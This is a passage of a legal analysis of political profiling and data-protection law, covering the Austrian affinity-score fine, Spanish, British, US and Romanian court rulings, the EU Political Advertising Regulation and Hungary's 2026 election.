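Litigation over the fine then lasted almost seven years, mostly over an issue unrelated to politics. In November 2020, the Federal Administrative Court confirmed the ban on the affinities but annulled the fine the same day, because the authority had not named an employee or manager whose wrongdoing it attributed to the company. Austrian case law seemed to require this. The authority appealed. A Berlin court had just put a similar question to the Court of Justice, as the VwGH (2022) noted, so the Austrian judges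 suspended the case until the Court of Justice ruled. In December 2023, in *Deutsche Wohnen* (C-807/21), it held that an authority may fine a company without identifying the individual responsible, if the company acted intentionally or negligently.

GRC Report's *Austrian High Court Upholds €13 Million GDPR Fine Over Political Profiling* gives the rest of the chronology. The Supreme Administrative Court sent the case back, and in December 2024 the lower court set the fine at €16 million, citing mitigating circumstances that had arisen during the long proceedings. The company appealed again. Austria's Constitutional Court declined to hear the appeal in December 2025, and on June 24, 2026 the Supreme Administrative Court set the fine at €13 million, plus €100,000 in costs. About 2.2 million people had received affinity scores, so the fine comes to about €5.90 per person.

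The company's data-protection manager and data-protection officer had examined the scores but wrongly concluded that they were not personal data, so they never considered Article 9, the VwGH (2026) found. The judges counted this review in the company's favor when they set the fine, but still found gross negligence. They also refused to disregard deterrence merely because the company was already under a ban. According to GRC Report, they measured the fine against the revenue of the whole corporate group, not just the income from selling the scores. This can considerably increase a large company's fine for a small sideline.

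Under this case, the campaign's 80% estimate about Anna is protected data in Austria, and very probably elsewhere in the EU. The estimate is also more closely connected to her than the Austrian scores were to the people they described, because it is based on her own petition and magazines.

### Whether everything becomes sensitive

If deductions, probabilities and mistakes all count, it is hard to name personal data that Article 9 does not cover. People can guess ethnic origin from a surname, religion from a grocery order, and voting preference from a street address. This would severely restrict businesses, which cannot rely on their ordinary commercial interests to justify using special category data, as they often can with other data. A furniture shop that keeps Anna's address for deliveries would need her explicit consent because tenants in her street tend to vote Green. The Austrian company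 warned of this expansion, and critics of the EU judgments share the worry.

Austria's Supreme Administrative Court (VwGH) distinguished the affinity scores from the data used to calculate them. It agreed that data do not become sensitive just because someone could draw vague conclusions from them. The court held that an indirect hint is enough only if an average, objective outsider could recognize the political opinion in it. The scores clearly met this test because they named parties. The case did not concern the addresses and demographic data behind the scores, so the ruling does not stop the furniture shop from keeping its delivery list.

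This reply works well for files that contain a party label, but a language model can write Anna's email directly from her petition and subscriptions, without anyone storing the word "Green". If only labels count, the campaign could avoid Article 9 by not storing a label, which the software no longer needs.

One way to close the gap is to look at the purpose of the processing, which distinguishes a shop that uses an address to deliver a sofa from a campaign that uses it to work out a vote. The Austrian Supreme Court mentioned the possibility that harmless data fall under Article 9 once someone processes them to infer politics, but left the question open. *Meta Platforms* does not necessarily exclude such a test. The Court of Justice called the company's aim irrelevant, but it was deciding that a company cannot escape the ban by lacking such an aim. A company that has the aim could still be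 treated differently from the shop.

A purpose test would answer most of the objection and still cover political profiling. It would not help with mixed datasets, where the objection is strongest. A platform that records everything its users do, or a developer that copies a large part of the web, is bound to collect some political opinions. After *Meta Platforms*, the ban can apply to the whole collection if even one sensitive item cannot be separated from the rest.

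### The Digital Omnibus

The mixed-data problem is one reason for the Commission's proposed Digital Omnibus. ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* (2026) points out that, on a strict reading of Article 9, large-scale AI training would be permanently unlawful because developers cannot avoid gathering some special category data.

A draft that leaked in November 2025 would have limited the protection of most special categories to data that reveal a trait directly. That would have undone *OT* and probably taken the Austrian scores out of that protection. The Commission dropped the idea from the proposal it published later that month. The published proposal's exception for AI, Article 9(2)(k), requires a developer to try to avoid collecting special category data, to remove any it finds, and, if removal would take disproportionate effort, to keep the data from reaching outputs or third parties.

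The member states tightened this exception during negotiations. By mid-2026, according to ztfr.eu, their text covered only data that remain in a dataset incidentally. Developers could keep such data only if deletion was impossible or manifestly disproportionate, and they had to check their safeguards regularly and document the results throughout the system's life. They would also still need an ordinary legal ground under Article 6 of the GDPR.

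That wording does not allow a campaign to profile voters, because the campaign sets out to estimate Anna's vote, whereas an opinion that slips into a training set is incidental. But a developer could lawfully keep some political opinions in the training data, and the model could become better at guessing other people's. The digital-rights network EDRi raised a related objection to an early Council draft in its *Assessment of the first draft*, saying that sensitive data could stay inside AI systems even with the added safeguards.

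The narrower definition of personal data, which the governments rejected, would have mattered most for pseudonymized data, in which a code replaces the person's name. A file on customer 48213 might have fallen outside Article 9 if the company holding it could not trace the number to Anna. Rudl (2026) reported in *EU-Länder einig beim Daten-Omnibus* that the governments' October position still introduces new rules on pseudonymization, and that the European Data Protection Board would give technical and legal advice on them. EDRi had warned in the spring that such guidance could lead companies to treat pseudonymized files as outside the GDPR even though someone could still identify the people in them.

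The governments would still let companies rely on legitimate interest to train AI, though people could object. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against this position. Rudl mentions that Germany wanted the effects assessed first and disagreed over cookie rules, so the vote was not simply a defense of stricter privacy.

The European Parliament expects to agree on its position in February 2027 and can't start negotiating with the governments until it does. Its members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments to the data-protection parts of the package. noyb's *Ranking* (2026) scored them by whether they would strengthen or weaken privacy. The center-right European People's Party, the largest group, scored as the most hostile to existing protections, while the Social Democrats, the Greens and the Left had clearly positive scores. The liberal Renew group scored zero overall, although five of its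 members were among the ten who opposed the Commission most strongly. noyb campaigns against the package and chose the scoring criteria, so the scores are better evidence of where the groups disagree than of how they will vote.

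## What constitutional courts have allowed and forbidden

Constitutions limit how far legislators can loosen or tighten the rules on political data. In 2019 Spain's Constitutional Court annulled a law because it gave parties too much freedom in handling data on voters' political opinions. In 2011 the US Supreme Court struck down a law on doctors' data because it restricted speech, and the Court's reasoning would threaten some bans on political profiling. In 2024 Romania's Constitutional Court annulled an election because of a digital campaign, but its ruling barely dealt with personal data.

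### The Spanish law and its three defects

In 2018, Spain's parliament added Article 58 bis to the electoral law through the same act that adapted the country's data-protection law to the GDPR. The Socialist group had proposed the article to prevent cases like Cambridge Analytica, but its first paragraph gave parties a new permission to collect people's political opinions "in the framework of their electoral activities", on grounds of public interest, if they offered "adequate safeguards". The article did not specify these safeguards.

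The original proposal was stricter. Before systematically profiling voters to send them propaganda on social media, a campaign would have had to assess the risks. It would also have had to tell recipients who was responsible and what criteria it had used to select them. Parliament dropped these rules, as the Ombudsman pointed out to the Constitutional Court (Tribunal Constitucional). According to *La inconstitucional habilitación a los partidos políticos para recabar datos* (Jove Villares, 2021), the act had unanimous support until the Senate's final vote, when 21 senators opposed it, mainly because of the new article.

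The Ombudsman challenged the first paragraph on March 5, 2019. The court ruled unanimously on May 22, four days before local and European elections. Jove Villares calls that speed unusual. The judges accepted that the GDPR does not rule out such a law, because Recital 56 allows for one. But control over one's own data is a fundamental right in Spain, and a law may restrict it only for a specific, legitimate purpose and under precise conditions. The judges found three defects, each enough to make the paragraph unconstitutional.

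The paragraph did not define a purpose for collecting people's opinions. It mentioned only the "public interest", and the government's lawyer could add only that democracy works better when parties know what voters think. The judges found this close to circular, because parties exist to make democracy work and almost anything they do could serve that end. Without a defined purpose, no court could judge whether the collection was necessary or proportionate, and the parties would in effect set the limits of their own permission.

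It also had no clear limits. Its only restriction was to "electoral activities", which parties can carry on all year, in a country that holds elections often. The next paragraph of the same article used the narrower term "electoral period", so the legislators could have been more precise. They also did not specify where parties could get the data or how they could use it.

Finally, the law contained no safeguards of its own. The government argued that parties could find them in the GDPR and the Spanish data-protection act. The judges replied that those texts have 99 and 97 articles, none with safeguards specifically for political opinions, so each party would have had to work out for itself which safeguards applied. The law that permits the processing must contain the safeguards or refer expressly and precisely to other rules that do.

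After finding these defects, the court did not rule on the Ombudsman's other arguments, including the claim that mass data processing and AI can divert voters' will. The judgment therefore does not support the idea that profiling manipulates people, though it considerably strengthens objections to the files themselves. The judges held that a lack of safeguards interferes with the right to data protection about as gravely as a direct intrusion would, and they did not require evidence that any party had harmed anyone.

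### What the ruling left in force

The Ombudsman had challenged only the first paragraph, so the court annulled only that paragraph. Parties may still use personal data from websites and other public sources for political activities during the electoral period. Electronic election messages do not count as commercial communications, so they are exempt from the Spanish rule requiring advertisers to get prior permission. Parties must clearly label these messages as electoral and give recipients a simple, free way to object.

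The surviving permission to use public data covers personal data in general, though Jove Villares reads it as limited to data that people have manifestly made public. A party might therefore argue that it can still collect opinions that voters post openly under their own names, but it could not make that argument for opinions it had inferred from other data.

Spain's data-protection agency had tried to repair the article before the court ruled. The Agencia Española de Protección de Datos' *Circular 1/2019, de 7 de marzo* (2019) set out how the agency would apply Article 58 bis:

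- Only parties and other groups standing in an election could collect political opinions, only in the area where they were standing, and only during the electoral period.
- They could collect only opinions that people had freely expressed in sources open to anyone, which excluded posts visible to a limited circle.
- They could not use big data or AI to infer a person's ideology from other data.
- Microtargeting was forbidden. Profiles could describe broad categories of voters but not individuals.
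- Parties had to appoint a data-protection officer, assess the risks and consult the agency, or send it their assessment, at least 14 weeks before the electoral period began.
- They could not pass the data to third parties and had to delete them after the election.

These rules would have stopped the campaign that profiled Anna. It could perhaps have noted her view on rents if her petition signature was public, but the circular prohibits estimates like the 80% one. The deadline is harder to defend, because before a snap election a party could meet it only by preparing its paperwork before anyone had called the vote.

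The agency's circular could not save the first paragraph of Article 58 bis, because a circular ranks below a law. Jove Villares quotes the legal scholar Arenas Ramiro (2019), who says the agency is not the right route for doing the legislature's job. Jove Villares argues that the circular still applies to the rest of the article, and the Agencia Española de Protección de Datos listed it among its current resolutions in *Administrative resolutions*, a page last updated in March 2025. The circular's scope is less certain, however, because it concerns political opinions collected under Article 58 bis, and the court annulled the paragraph that expressly allowed parties to collect them.

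### Whether a better law could pass

The judges wrote that only the legislature could fix the defects, which implies that they can be fixed. Jove Villares suggests that a new law would have to settle how long parties may keep the data, how they store them, what they use them for, who can see them and whether anyone else may receive them. He recommends borrowing from the circular and from EU rules that penalize European parties for exploiting data-protection breaches to influence European elections.

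The purpose would be the most difficult part. García Sanz (2019), in *Tratamiento de datos personales de las opiniones políticas en el marco electoral*, argued that the GDPR offers parties many provisions based on public interest. Jove Villares reports that she sees the essential interest as refining and forming public opinion during elections. That seems little more precise than the democratic purpose the court rejected. Jove Villares finds it hard to name, even in the abstract, a fault in Spain's electoral system that parties could correct by collecting people's political opinions. He also wonders how letting parties profile voters was supposed to protect voters from profiling.

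The court would probably uphold a law close to the circular, one that let parties record what people openly say, under supervision and for a few weeks. A law that let parties infer opinions with AI would be at much greater risk of being struck down, because the court would then have to consider the arguments it left aside in 2019. In its reasoning on data protection, it had already said that freedom of ideology includes a right to keep one's political views secret, and software that infers those views takes that secrecy away.

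### The British permission

The United Kingdom lets registered parties process data revealing political opinions without consent, which Spain's parliament also tried to allow. Under the *Data Protection Act 2018*, the processing must be "necessary for the purposes of the person's or organisation's political activities", which include campaigning, fund-raising, political surveys and casework (help for individual constituents). A party may not rely on this permission if the processing is "likely to cause substantial damage or substantial distress to a person". It must also stop within a reasonable period if someone tells it to in writing.

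Open Rights Group (2020), a British digital-rights organization, described the permission as one of the more disputed parts of the act. The group asked the ICO to state plainly whether parties needed separate explicit consent for techniques such as lookalike audiences.

The permission survived the latest reform. The ICO's *Special category data* guidance notes that all the data-protection provisions of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 are in force, and still describes the same four conditions. The ICO interprets them in ways that matter for profiling:

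- Political opinions include those that a party or someone else has inferred, however confident or unsure they are of the result.
- A party cannot rely on the permission if it could achieve the same campaigning purpose without data on people's opinions.
- Only registered parties can use it, and only for political opinions. A party that guesses people's religion from their names to send them festival greetings needs their explicit consent.
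- The party must have a policy document explaining how it complies.

In Britain, a registered party could lawfully hold the 80% estimate about Anna if it could show that it needed the estimate. If one good email about rents works almost as well on everyone as tailored messages do, the party will struggle to show that it must know how each recipient votes. Anna could also order the party to stop, but she would first have to find out about the file. A pressure group or a chatbot company would need her explicit consent to hold the estimate.

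Jove Villares considers the British act more precise than the Spanish one because it defines political activities. He also says it sets a time limit, but the provision contains none, and the ICO treats the list of activities as open-ended. British parties can keep records of people's political opinions between elections and obtain them from private sources. The act includes a few safeguards, which the Spanish paragraph did not, but it might still have failed the Spanish court's test of clear limits. It has faced no equivalent test in Britain, where judges can declare an act of Parliament incompatible with human rights but cannot annul it.

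### Sorrell v. IMS Health

American courts, by contrast, first ask whether a restriction on data restricts speech. The leading case, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Sorrell v. IMS Health Inc.* (2011), concerned drug marketing, but its facts closely resemble political microtargeting. Pharmacies in Vermont recorded which drugs each doctor prescribed and sold the records, without patients' names, to data companies such as IMS Health, which analyzed each doctor's habits. Drug manufacturers used the results for "detailing", in which a sales representative visits a doctor to promote a new drug. Knowing what each doctor already prescribed helped representatives choose whom to visit and what to say.

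According to the lawyer Paul M. Smith (2011), Vermont barred pharmacies from selling the records to data companies or letting others use them for marketing, and barred manufacturers from using them to market drugs to doctors. The law firm Alston & Bird noted that the restrictions did not apply if the doctor consented. Researchers and Vermont's own program for educating doctors about prescription drugs could still use similar information, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia. Data companies and drug manufacturers sued, and won by six votes to three.

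Vermont argued that it was regulating a commodity. Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for the majority, answered that creating and disseminating information is speech. He also compared the law to a ban on trade magazines buying ink. Such a ban would make articles hard to publish even if it didn't mention them, and sales representatives are likewise less able to persuade without the records. Kennedy thought there was a strong argument that the records themselves were speech, but he did not need to decide the point.

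The law failed because it was selective. It restricted the records when manufacturers wanted them for marketing but left them available to others, so it burdened speech based on its content and the speaker's identity. The Constitution requires a strong justification for such a burden, and Vermont offered two. One was doctors' privacy. The majority was willing to assume that doctors had an interest in keeping their prescribing confidential, but concluded that the law was "not drawn to serve that interest" (quoted by the law blog Inside Privacy) because so many other people could see the records.

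Vermont also argued that sales visits led doctors to prescribe expensive drugs. The majority rejected this argument more firmly. A state may not silence speech out of fear that it might persuade people, according to Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Sorrell v. IMS Health Inc*. It also may not do so because people might make bad decisions with truthful information, especially when the audience is experienced doctors.

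Justice Stephen Breyer dissented, joined by Ruth Bader Ginsburg and Elena Kagan. He saw the law as an ordinary business regulation with an incidental effect on speech. He pointed out that the records existed because the state required pharmacies to keep them, and that governments routinely restrict what regulated companies may do with such information. He argued that if judges examined every such rule as a restriction on speech, they could overturn much economic regulation. He compared this to *Lochner v. New York* (1905), a discredited decision in which the Supreme Court struck down a limit on bakers' working hours. Smith found the dissent far more interesting than the majority opinion, and it is the better guide to what was at stake for privacy law.

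### How far Sorrell protects political profiling

An American state law that barred only campaigns from using data on voters' opinions to write messages would closely resemble Vermont's law. The main difference is that it would burden political speech, which the First Amendment protects more strongly than drug marketing. If the state argued that personalized messages are too persuasive, it would be relying on the argument that the majority rejected most clearly. A consent exception would probably not save the law, since Vermont's had one.

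A general privacy law has a better chance of being upheld. Kennedy wrote that the case would have been very different if Vermont had allowed disclosure of the records only in a few narrow and well-justified circumstances, as federal law does for patients' medical records. Article 9 of the GDPR, a general ban with listed exceptions, has roughly this form. A state that copied it would need to be careful with exceptions that favor particular speakers or purposes, because each one would make the law more like Vermont's.

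Immediately after the decision, even its supporters were unsure how far it reached. The chief counsel of the Washington Legal Foundation, a pro-business litigation group, wrote in the paper *Sorrell v. IMS Health* that the ruling's meaning for First Amendment doctrine was far from clear. He also observed that the consumer group Public Citizen had changed sides. Its lawyers had won the 1976 case that gave advertising constitutional protection, but the group supported Vermont's restrictions in this case.

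Lower courts have since upheld some privacy laws. In *Boelter v. Hearst Communications* (2016), a federal judge in New York upheld a Michigan law that stopped publishers from disclosing which magazines people subscribed to. The judge treated the sale of subscriber lists as commercial speech, which receives weaker protection. In *ACLU v. Clearview AI* (2021), an Illinois judge accepted that Clearview's collection of face scans involved some protected expression, but let a lawsuit under the state's biometric privacy law go ahead because the law did not depend on the content of anyone's speech.

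Other decisions went the opposite way. In 2023, a federal judge in California relied on *Sorrell* to block a state law that restricted how online services could use children's data. In 2024, an appeals court upheld the block only for the requirement that companies report on the risk of harmful content, and sent the rest back for more analysis.

The Supreme Court case closest to campaigning is *Barr v. American Association of Political Consultants* (2020). Political consultants wanted to make automated calls to mobile phones, which federal law prohibited except to collect debts owed to the government. The Court held that Congress could not favor debt collectors over political speakers, but it removed the exception and kept the ban, so the consultants still could not make the calls. A restriction that treats speakers equally can therefore survive even if it hinders campaigns. However, the calls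 intruded on people whether or not the caller knew anything about them, whereas people may not know for years that someone keeps a file on their politics.

Scholars disagree over which line of cases better reflects *Sorrell*. Ashutosh Bhagwat argued in 2012 that the decision endangered much of privacy law because its reasoning treats the disclosure of data as speech. Neil Richards answered in *Why Data Privacy Law Is (Mostly) Constitutional* (2015) that the Court had objected to a law that discriminated between speakers, and that ordinary rules on commercial data remain valid. On voter files, Ira Rubinstein's *Voter Privacy in the Age of Big Data* (2014) recommended requiring campaigns to disclose their data practices, partly because a direct restriction would face serious First Amendment objections. Richards is more persuasive on data brokers, since the Court expressly left room for broad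 privacy laws. His argument applies less well to a campaign's own files, which it compiles for political speech.

American legislators therefore take less legal risk if they act before the data reach a campaign. They could bar publishers and apps from selling their customers' data to any buyer. The campaign would then have less to put in Anna's file, though it could still use public records and whatever she told its canvassers or chatbot.

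### Romania annuls an election

On November 24, 2024, Călin Georgescu, a nationalist independent whom most polls had put in single digits, won the first round of Romania's presidential election with about 23% of the vote. He had campaigned largely on TikTok and declared no spending. The Constitutional Court ordered a recount and confirmed the result on December 2. Two days later, the president published intelligence documents describing thousands of coordinated TikTok accounts and undeclared payments to influencers who promoted Georgescu. On December 6, after voting in the runoff had begun abroad, the court unanimously annulled the whole election.

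The judges found that breaches of electoral law in the campaign had distorted the vote and denied the candidates equal opportunities. They cited the opaque use of digital technologies and artificial intelligence, money from undeclared sources, and election material without the labels Romanian law requires. In their view, one candidate had gained exceptional exposure through the abuse of social media algorithms. They reasoned that a free vote depends on voters' ability to form an opinion from correct information, and that the state must protect voters from unlawful influence.

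Personal data played almost no part in this reasoning. Citing the EU's Political Advertising Regulation, the judges noted that targeting techniques can help turn political advertising into disinformation. But they did not find that anyone had compiled voters' opinions or written messages to fit individual profiles. TikTok chooses videos for each user based on their past behavior, so personal data probably helped determine who saw Georgescu, but the court treated this as a matter of unfair exposure. Deleting all records of voters' political opinions in Romania would not have prevented most of the conduct the court condemned.

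Opponents of Georgescu as well as his supporters criticized the ruling. Elena Lasconi, the liberal who had qualified for the runoff against him, condemned it as an attack on democracy. The court had reversed itself within four days, relying largely on intelligence summaries that neither the candidates nor the public could test. It did not estimate how many votes the campaign had changed. A small number could have mattered, because fewer than 3,000 votes separated Lasconi from the candidate in third place, but the judges did not rely on that margin.

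The Venice Commission, which advises European states on constitutional law, published a report on annulled elections in January 2025. It recommended that courts annul elections only in exceptional circumstances, specify the violations and the evidence, and not rely on classified intelligence alone. It also warned that breaches of the law through online campaigning are difficult to prove. It did not rule on whether the Romanian judges had been right. Georgescu complained to the European Court of Human Rights, which rejected the case because the right he invoked covers only elections to legislatures. Romania's election authorities barred him from the new election, which Nicușor Dan, the mayor of Bucharest, won in May 2025.

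### The data, the speaker or the vote

The Spanish court protected Anna's data. Her case would succeed there if a vague law allowed a party to compile her opinions, whether or not the party's emails worked. But the judgment does not apply to a chatbot that persuades strangers, unless the operator records what they say about politics.

The majority in *Sorrell* protected the speaker, and under its reasoning the persuasive power of personalized AI is a poor argument for restricting data. The better a campaign can show that its messages persuade, the more clearly the restriction burdens its speech. A US state that wants to limit political profiling therefore has a stronger case if it argues from privacy and applies the same rule to advertisers, insurers and campaigns.

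The Romanian court's approach, which was to protect the vote, is the only one of the three that could apply to a persuasive chatbot that has no personal data. It also requires judges to decide when persuasion becomes manipulation. The Spanish court avoided that question in 2019, while the Romanian court was willing to answer it within days, without evidence of how many people had changed their minds.

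## The European rules on targeting political advertisements

Since October 10, 2025, campaigns that use personal data to target online advertisements at voters in the EU have had to meet stricter conditions than the GDPR's. These conditions come from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/900 on the transparency and targeting of political advertising* (2024), or Political Advertising Regulation. The regulation requires labels on political advertisements, online and offline, with details of who paid for them and how much. It also limits the use of personal data to decide who sees them, but only online. If a volunteer puts a leaflet through Anna's door because the campaign's file lists her as a likely Green, only the GDPR applies to that use of her data.

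The limits cover targeting, which includes excluding people as well as selecting them, and "ad-delivery techniques", the automated optimization a platform uses to decide which users see an advertisement. Neither definition refers to the wording of the message. But an email that a language model writes for Anna alone almost certainly counts as targeting, because the campaign uses her data to address it only to her.

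### The conditions for targeting

Article 18 allows these techniques only if the controller meets all of its conditions. First, the controller must have collected the data from the person herself, which excludes the file on local residents that the campaign bought. A party can still build its own list by asking people on its website or at their doors.

The person must also have given explicit consent to the use of her data for political advertising, separately from anything else she agreed to, including the platform's general terms. If someone refuses, the platform must offer her an equivalent version of the service without political advertising. If she has refused by automated means, such as a browser signal, the platform may not ask again unless circumstances have changed substantially. Under Recital 80, controllers need consent even for data that a person has made public, although the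 GDPR's ban on using political opinions has an exception for such data.

Even with consent, targeting political advertisements must not involve profiling with special category data. An estimate of Anna's party preference therefore cannot legally be used to choose which political advertisements she sees.

Finally, controllers may not target anyone they know "with reasonable certainty" to be at least a year under the voting age. Where the voting age is 18, a campaign may target a 17-year-old but not a 16-year-old. Controllers do not have to collect extra data to check ages, so the rule gives little protection to teenagers whose age a platform does not know.

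### Why consent does not lift the profiling ban

Explicit consent can lift the GDPR's ban on processing political opinions, but under Article 18 it is only one of several requirements. Suppose Anna ticks a box that reads "Use my political views to choose the political advertisements I see". The data come from her, and her consent is explicit and separate. The campaign still cannot use those views to profile her, because Article 18 separately bans such profiling. Under Recital 77, controllers cannot rely on any of the exceptions in Article 9(2) of the GDPR to use such profiling for online political advertising.

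Under Recital 79, the ban also applies when a controller uses ordinary data to sort people by assumed belief, whether or not the inference is correct and whatever the controller calls the category. This matters for proxies, such as interests that indicate ethnic origin. After the 2024 European elections, the Belgian newspaper *De Tijd* and a group of researchers found that the far-right party Vlaams Belang had systematically excluded people interested in African countries or Turkish football clubs from its advertisements, many of which opposed migration. The legal scholar van Drunen, in *What the Political Advertising Regulation Can Do for Researchers (and Vice Versa)*, describes this as skirting existing bans on ethnic profiling. Under Recital 79, calling the category "football" would not be a defense if the selection revealed people's ethnic origin.

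The rules are less clear about opinions that people state themselves. A campaign that emails everyone who told it "I vote Green" could argue that this is not profiling because it is only reading a list. Recital 77 suggests otherwise, since it allows consent-based targeting only with data outside the special categories, but recitals are not binding. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) is responsible for writing guidelines on these articles. In a discussion paper for a March 2026 event, it was still asking companies and campaigners how they usually distinguish "permissible personalisation and prohibited profiling" (EDPB, 2026).

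### What counts as a political advertisement

The regulation defines political advertising by its source or its purpose. A message by, for or on behalf of a political actor counts unless it is purely private or purely commercial. Political actors include parties, candidates, elected officials, members of governments and organizations set up only to influence a vote. A message from anyone else counts if it is "liable and designed" to influence an election, a referendum, voting behavior or the making of laws and regulations. In both cases, the message must be one normally provided for payment, through in-house work or as part of an advertising campaign. The definition excludes official information about how to vote, opinions expressed in a personal capacity and unpaid editorial content in the media.

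Article 8 lists seven factors for deciding whether a message from someone who is not a political actor counts as political advertising: its content, sponsor, language, context (including timing), means of distribution, audience and objective. The European Commission published guidelines on these factors two days before the law took full effect. According to *Challenges of implementation of the regulation on political advertising*, a briefing for the European Parliament by Bressanelli and Bernardi (2026), the guidelines require a message to be both liable and designed to have political influence, so a message that swings an election without being designed to does not count. They require advertisers and publishers to judge this beforehand, by whether the message has a clear link to the political process, not by how many people it reaches. They also treat benefits such as discounts, travel and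 accommodation as payment.

These factors are enough to decide the easy cases. A company that pays for advertisements urging residents to support a new city plan for an old airfield is probably engaged in political advertising, because the plan would be a binding local rule. Van Drunen considers a harder case, in which an outdoor clothing company draws attention to climate change to sell jackets. He concludes that the factors are too broad to give much guidance, which leaves the decision to courts, regulators and, in practice, platforms.

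Parties and other non-profit bodies may write to their members, former members and newsletter subscribers without meeting the conditions of Article 18. This exemption applies only if they rely solely on subscription data that those people provided and do not use personal data to select recipients further or vary the messages. A party can send all its members the same newsletter about rents, but it loses the exemption if it sends tenants one version and homeowners another. The GDPR's exception for parties has no such condition, so this adds a restriction on tailoring messages, even to a party's own supporters.

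The European Commission's draft *Guidance to support the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2024/900* (2025) adds that the targeting rules bind parties that do their own targeting as well as advertising companies. Otherwise, a large party could avoid the rules by hiring its own data analysts.

### Supervision and penalties

National data-protection authorities supervise the targeting rules. Article 22 of the regulation gives them this power directly, so governments do not have to appoint them. They can impose fines up to the GDPR's maximum of €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is greater. A breach of Article 18 in the last month before an election counts as particularly serious. Controllers must publish their targeting policy, keep records, assess the risks every year and tell recipients which data they used and whether they used an AI system to target or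 deliver the advertisement.

The transparency duties, such as labeling, have different supervisors and a different maximum fine, 6% of annual income, budget or turnover. Each government must appoint the supervisors and set the penalties. The regulation sets no minimum penalty, and Bressanelli and Bernardi warn that companies could choose to base themselves in countries with weak penalties.

### How the Digital Services Act fits in

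Platforms were already subject to a similar ban. Article 26(3) of the Digital Services Act, the EU's general law on online services, bars them from showing users advertisements based on profiling with special category data, even if the user consents. The ban applies whether or not the advertisement is political.

| | GDPR, Article 9 | Digital Services Act, Article 26(3) | Political Advertising Regulation, Article 18 |
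|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Any controller | Online platforms | Any controller that targets or delivers online political advertisements |
| What it covers | All use of special category data | All advertisements on the platform | Online political advertisements |
| Can consent permit profiling by political opinion? | Usually | No | No |
| Who supervises | Data-protection authorities | The European Commission for the largest platforms, mainly national authorities for the rest | Data-protection authorities |

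The laws apply side by side. If the airfield company persuades Facebook that its advertisement is not political, Article 18 no longer applies, but Article 26(3) still bars Facebook from using residents' inferred politics to choose the audience. If the center-right campaign emails Anna directly, Article 26(3) does not apply because no platform is showing her an advertisement, but Article 18 still applies.

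For platforms, the new law's ban on political profiling largely repeated an existing one. The requirement of separate consent and the limit on where the data could come from were new. Both apply even to harmless data, such as age or a postcode, if the platform uses it to target a political advertisement.

### The platforms leave

Google suspended political advertising in the EU on September 22, 2025, and Meta had done the same by the time the regulation took full effect. Parties had relied on both companies' advertising services. According to Bressanelli and Bernardi, parties in the member states spent about €9 million on more than 30,000 Facebook and Instagram advertisements for the 2024 European elections, and users saw them about 90 million times.

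Google had announced its decision in November 2024, saying that the definition of political advertising now covered so many issues that such advertisements would be difficult to identify reliably at scale. Its own rules had covered only a narrow class of election advertisements. Who Targets Me attributed Meta's departure more to the data rules, so the two companies may have had different reasons. Some critics suspect that a company with Google's resources could have identified the advertisements. Michael McGrath, the commissioner who answered a parliamentary question on the matter, pointed out that the regulation does not ban political advertising.

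Google also removed seven years of EU political advertisements from its public archive, depriving researchers of much of the old record. The regulation provides for a European archive of online political advertisements, but the European Commission's *Transparency and targeting of political advertising* page dates the launch of a pilot version to October 12, 2026, a year after the rules took full effect. In the meantime, researchers had no complete new archive.

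### What happened in Hungary

Hungary's parliamentary election on April 12, 2026, was an early test of how campaigns would adapt. *Hungary’s Online Political Advertising Market in Transition* (2026), by the rights group Civil Liberties Union for Europe (Liberties), covers the months before the official campaign, up to February 20. It draws on the group's own monitoring and on work by Hungarian researchers and journalists.

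Paid political messages continued on Facebook despite the ban. Three new pages that looked like lifestyle or regional news outlets promoted videos of Bence Tuzson, the justice minister and a candidate. The pages ran 1,257 advertisements between October 9 and January 26, and Meta classified 45 of them, or 4%, as political. Another page, "Not Our War", paid to spread AI-generated videos about war in five municipalities of Tuzson's constituency. The page had a few hundred followers, but several of its videos reached hundreds of thousands of people. Meta had removed 15 of its 129 advertisements by mid-February, reportedly for violent images rather than political content.

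Meta caught some advertisements late. Twenty pages affiliated with Fidesz, the governing party at the time, ran 456 advertisements in six weeks. Meta had classified 31% of them as political by February 13 and 71% three days later. The main opposition party, Tisza, ran none on the pages the researchers tracked, and another opposition party ran one. A ban that only one side follows is less fair than a working ban or no ban.

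The archives had also become less useful. Meta had merged its political archive into its general one, where users have to click through a warning to see advertisements that broke its rules. Google deleted rule-breaking advertisements from its public archive, so researchers had to find them while they were still running, without a keyword search. On TikTok, which had long banned political advertising, a search for "Fidesz" returned 29 advertisements, while searches for Tisza and for both parties' leaders returned none. Liberties considered TikTok's search tool too erratic to rely on.

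No Hungarian authority was clearly in charge of the transparency rules. The media policy group Mérték asked the Ministry of Justice which authority would enforce the regulation and what penalties would apply. In January 2026 it published the ministry's answer, which was that it "does not process data" on these matters. Liberties concluded that Hungary had designated no authority and established no sanctions. Ireland, by contrast, had divided the work among its electoral commission, media regulator and data-protection authority the day before the rules took full effect. Hungary's data-protection authority did already have power over the targeting rules. But an advertisement that Meta treats as non-political comes without the required information about targeting, so the authority would have had little information to act on.

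The "Not Our War" page selected people by where they lived, and nothing in the Hungarian findings shows that Fidesz used voters' political opinions to choose its audience. A campaign would need consent to use personal data to target people by location, but it would not need to know their political opinions.

### Protection or concealment

The argument that the law protected voters rests on how platforms used to sell political advertising. An advertiser could buy access to profiles it had never seen, and delivery software then refined the audience in ways that even the advertiser did not understand. Recital 74 of the regulation describes the danger of campaigns finding people's vulnerabilities and reaching them when they are most receptive. After October 2025, campaigns could no longer openly buy this service for political messages from the two most important companies. On this view, the companies'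 choice to leave the market instead of asking users for consent suggests how much the old business depended on not asking.

There is little evidence of how much voters gained. Van Drunen notes that researchers still do not know how common manipulative targeting was or how it affected votes, partly because platforms withheld the data. The Hungarian advertisements also weaken the claim that the service disappeared. Meta presumably delivered those it missed like commercial advertisements, using the same optimization and no separate consent for political use. Article 26(3) still applied to them, but the stricter conditions of Article 18 had no practical effect.

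There is firmer evidence that the law made campaigning harder to see, at least for Hungary. Political messages moved to pages with misleading names, and the public records became worse. Liberties also reported that influencers close to the government traveled to a European summit with the prime minister and posted often from there. It expects paid posts of this kind to be missing from the European archive, though van Drunen counts influencers among the publishers that must submit their political advertisements within 72 hours.

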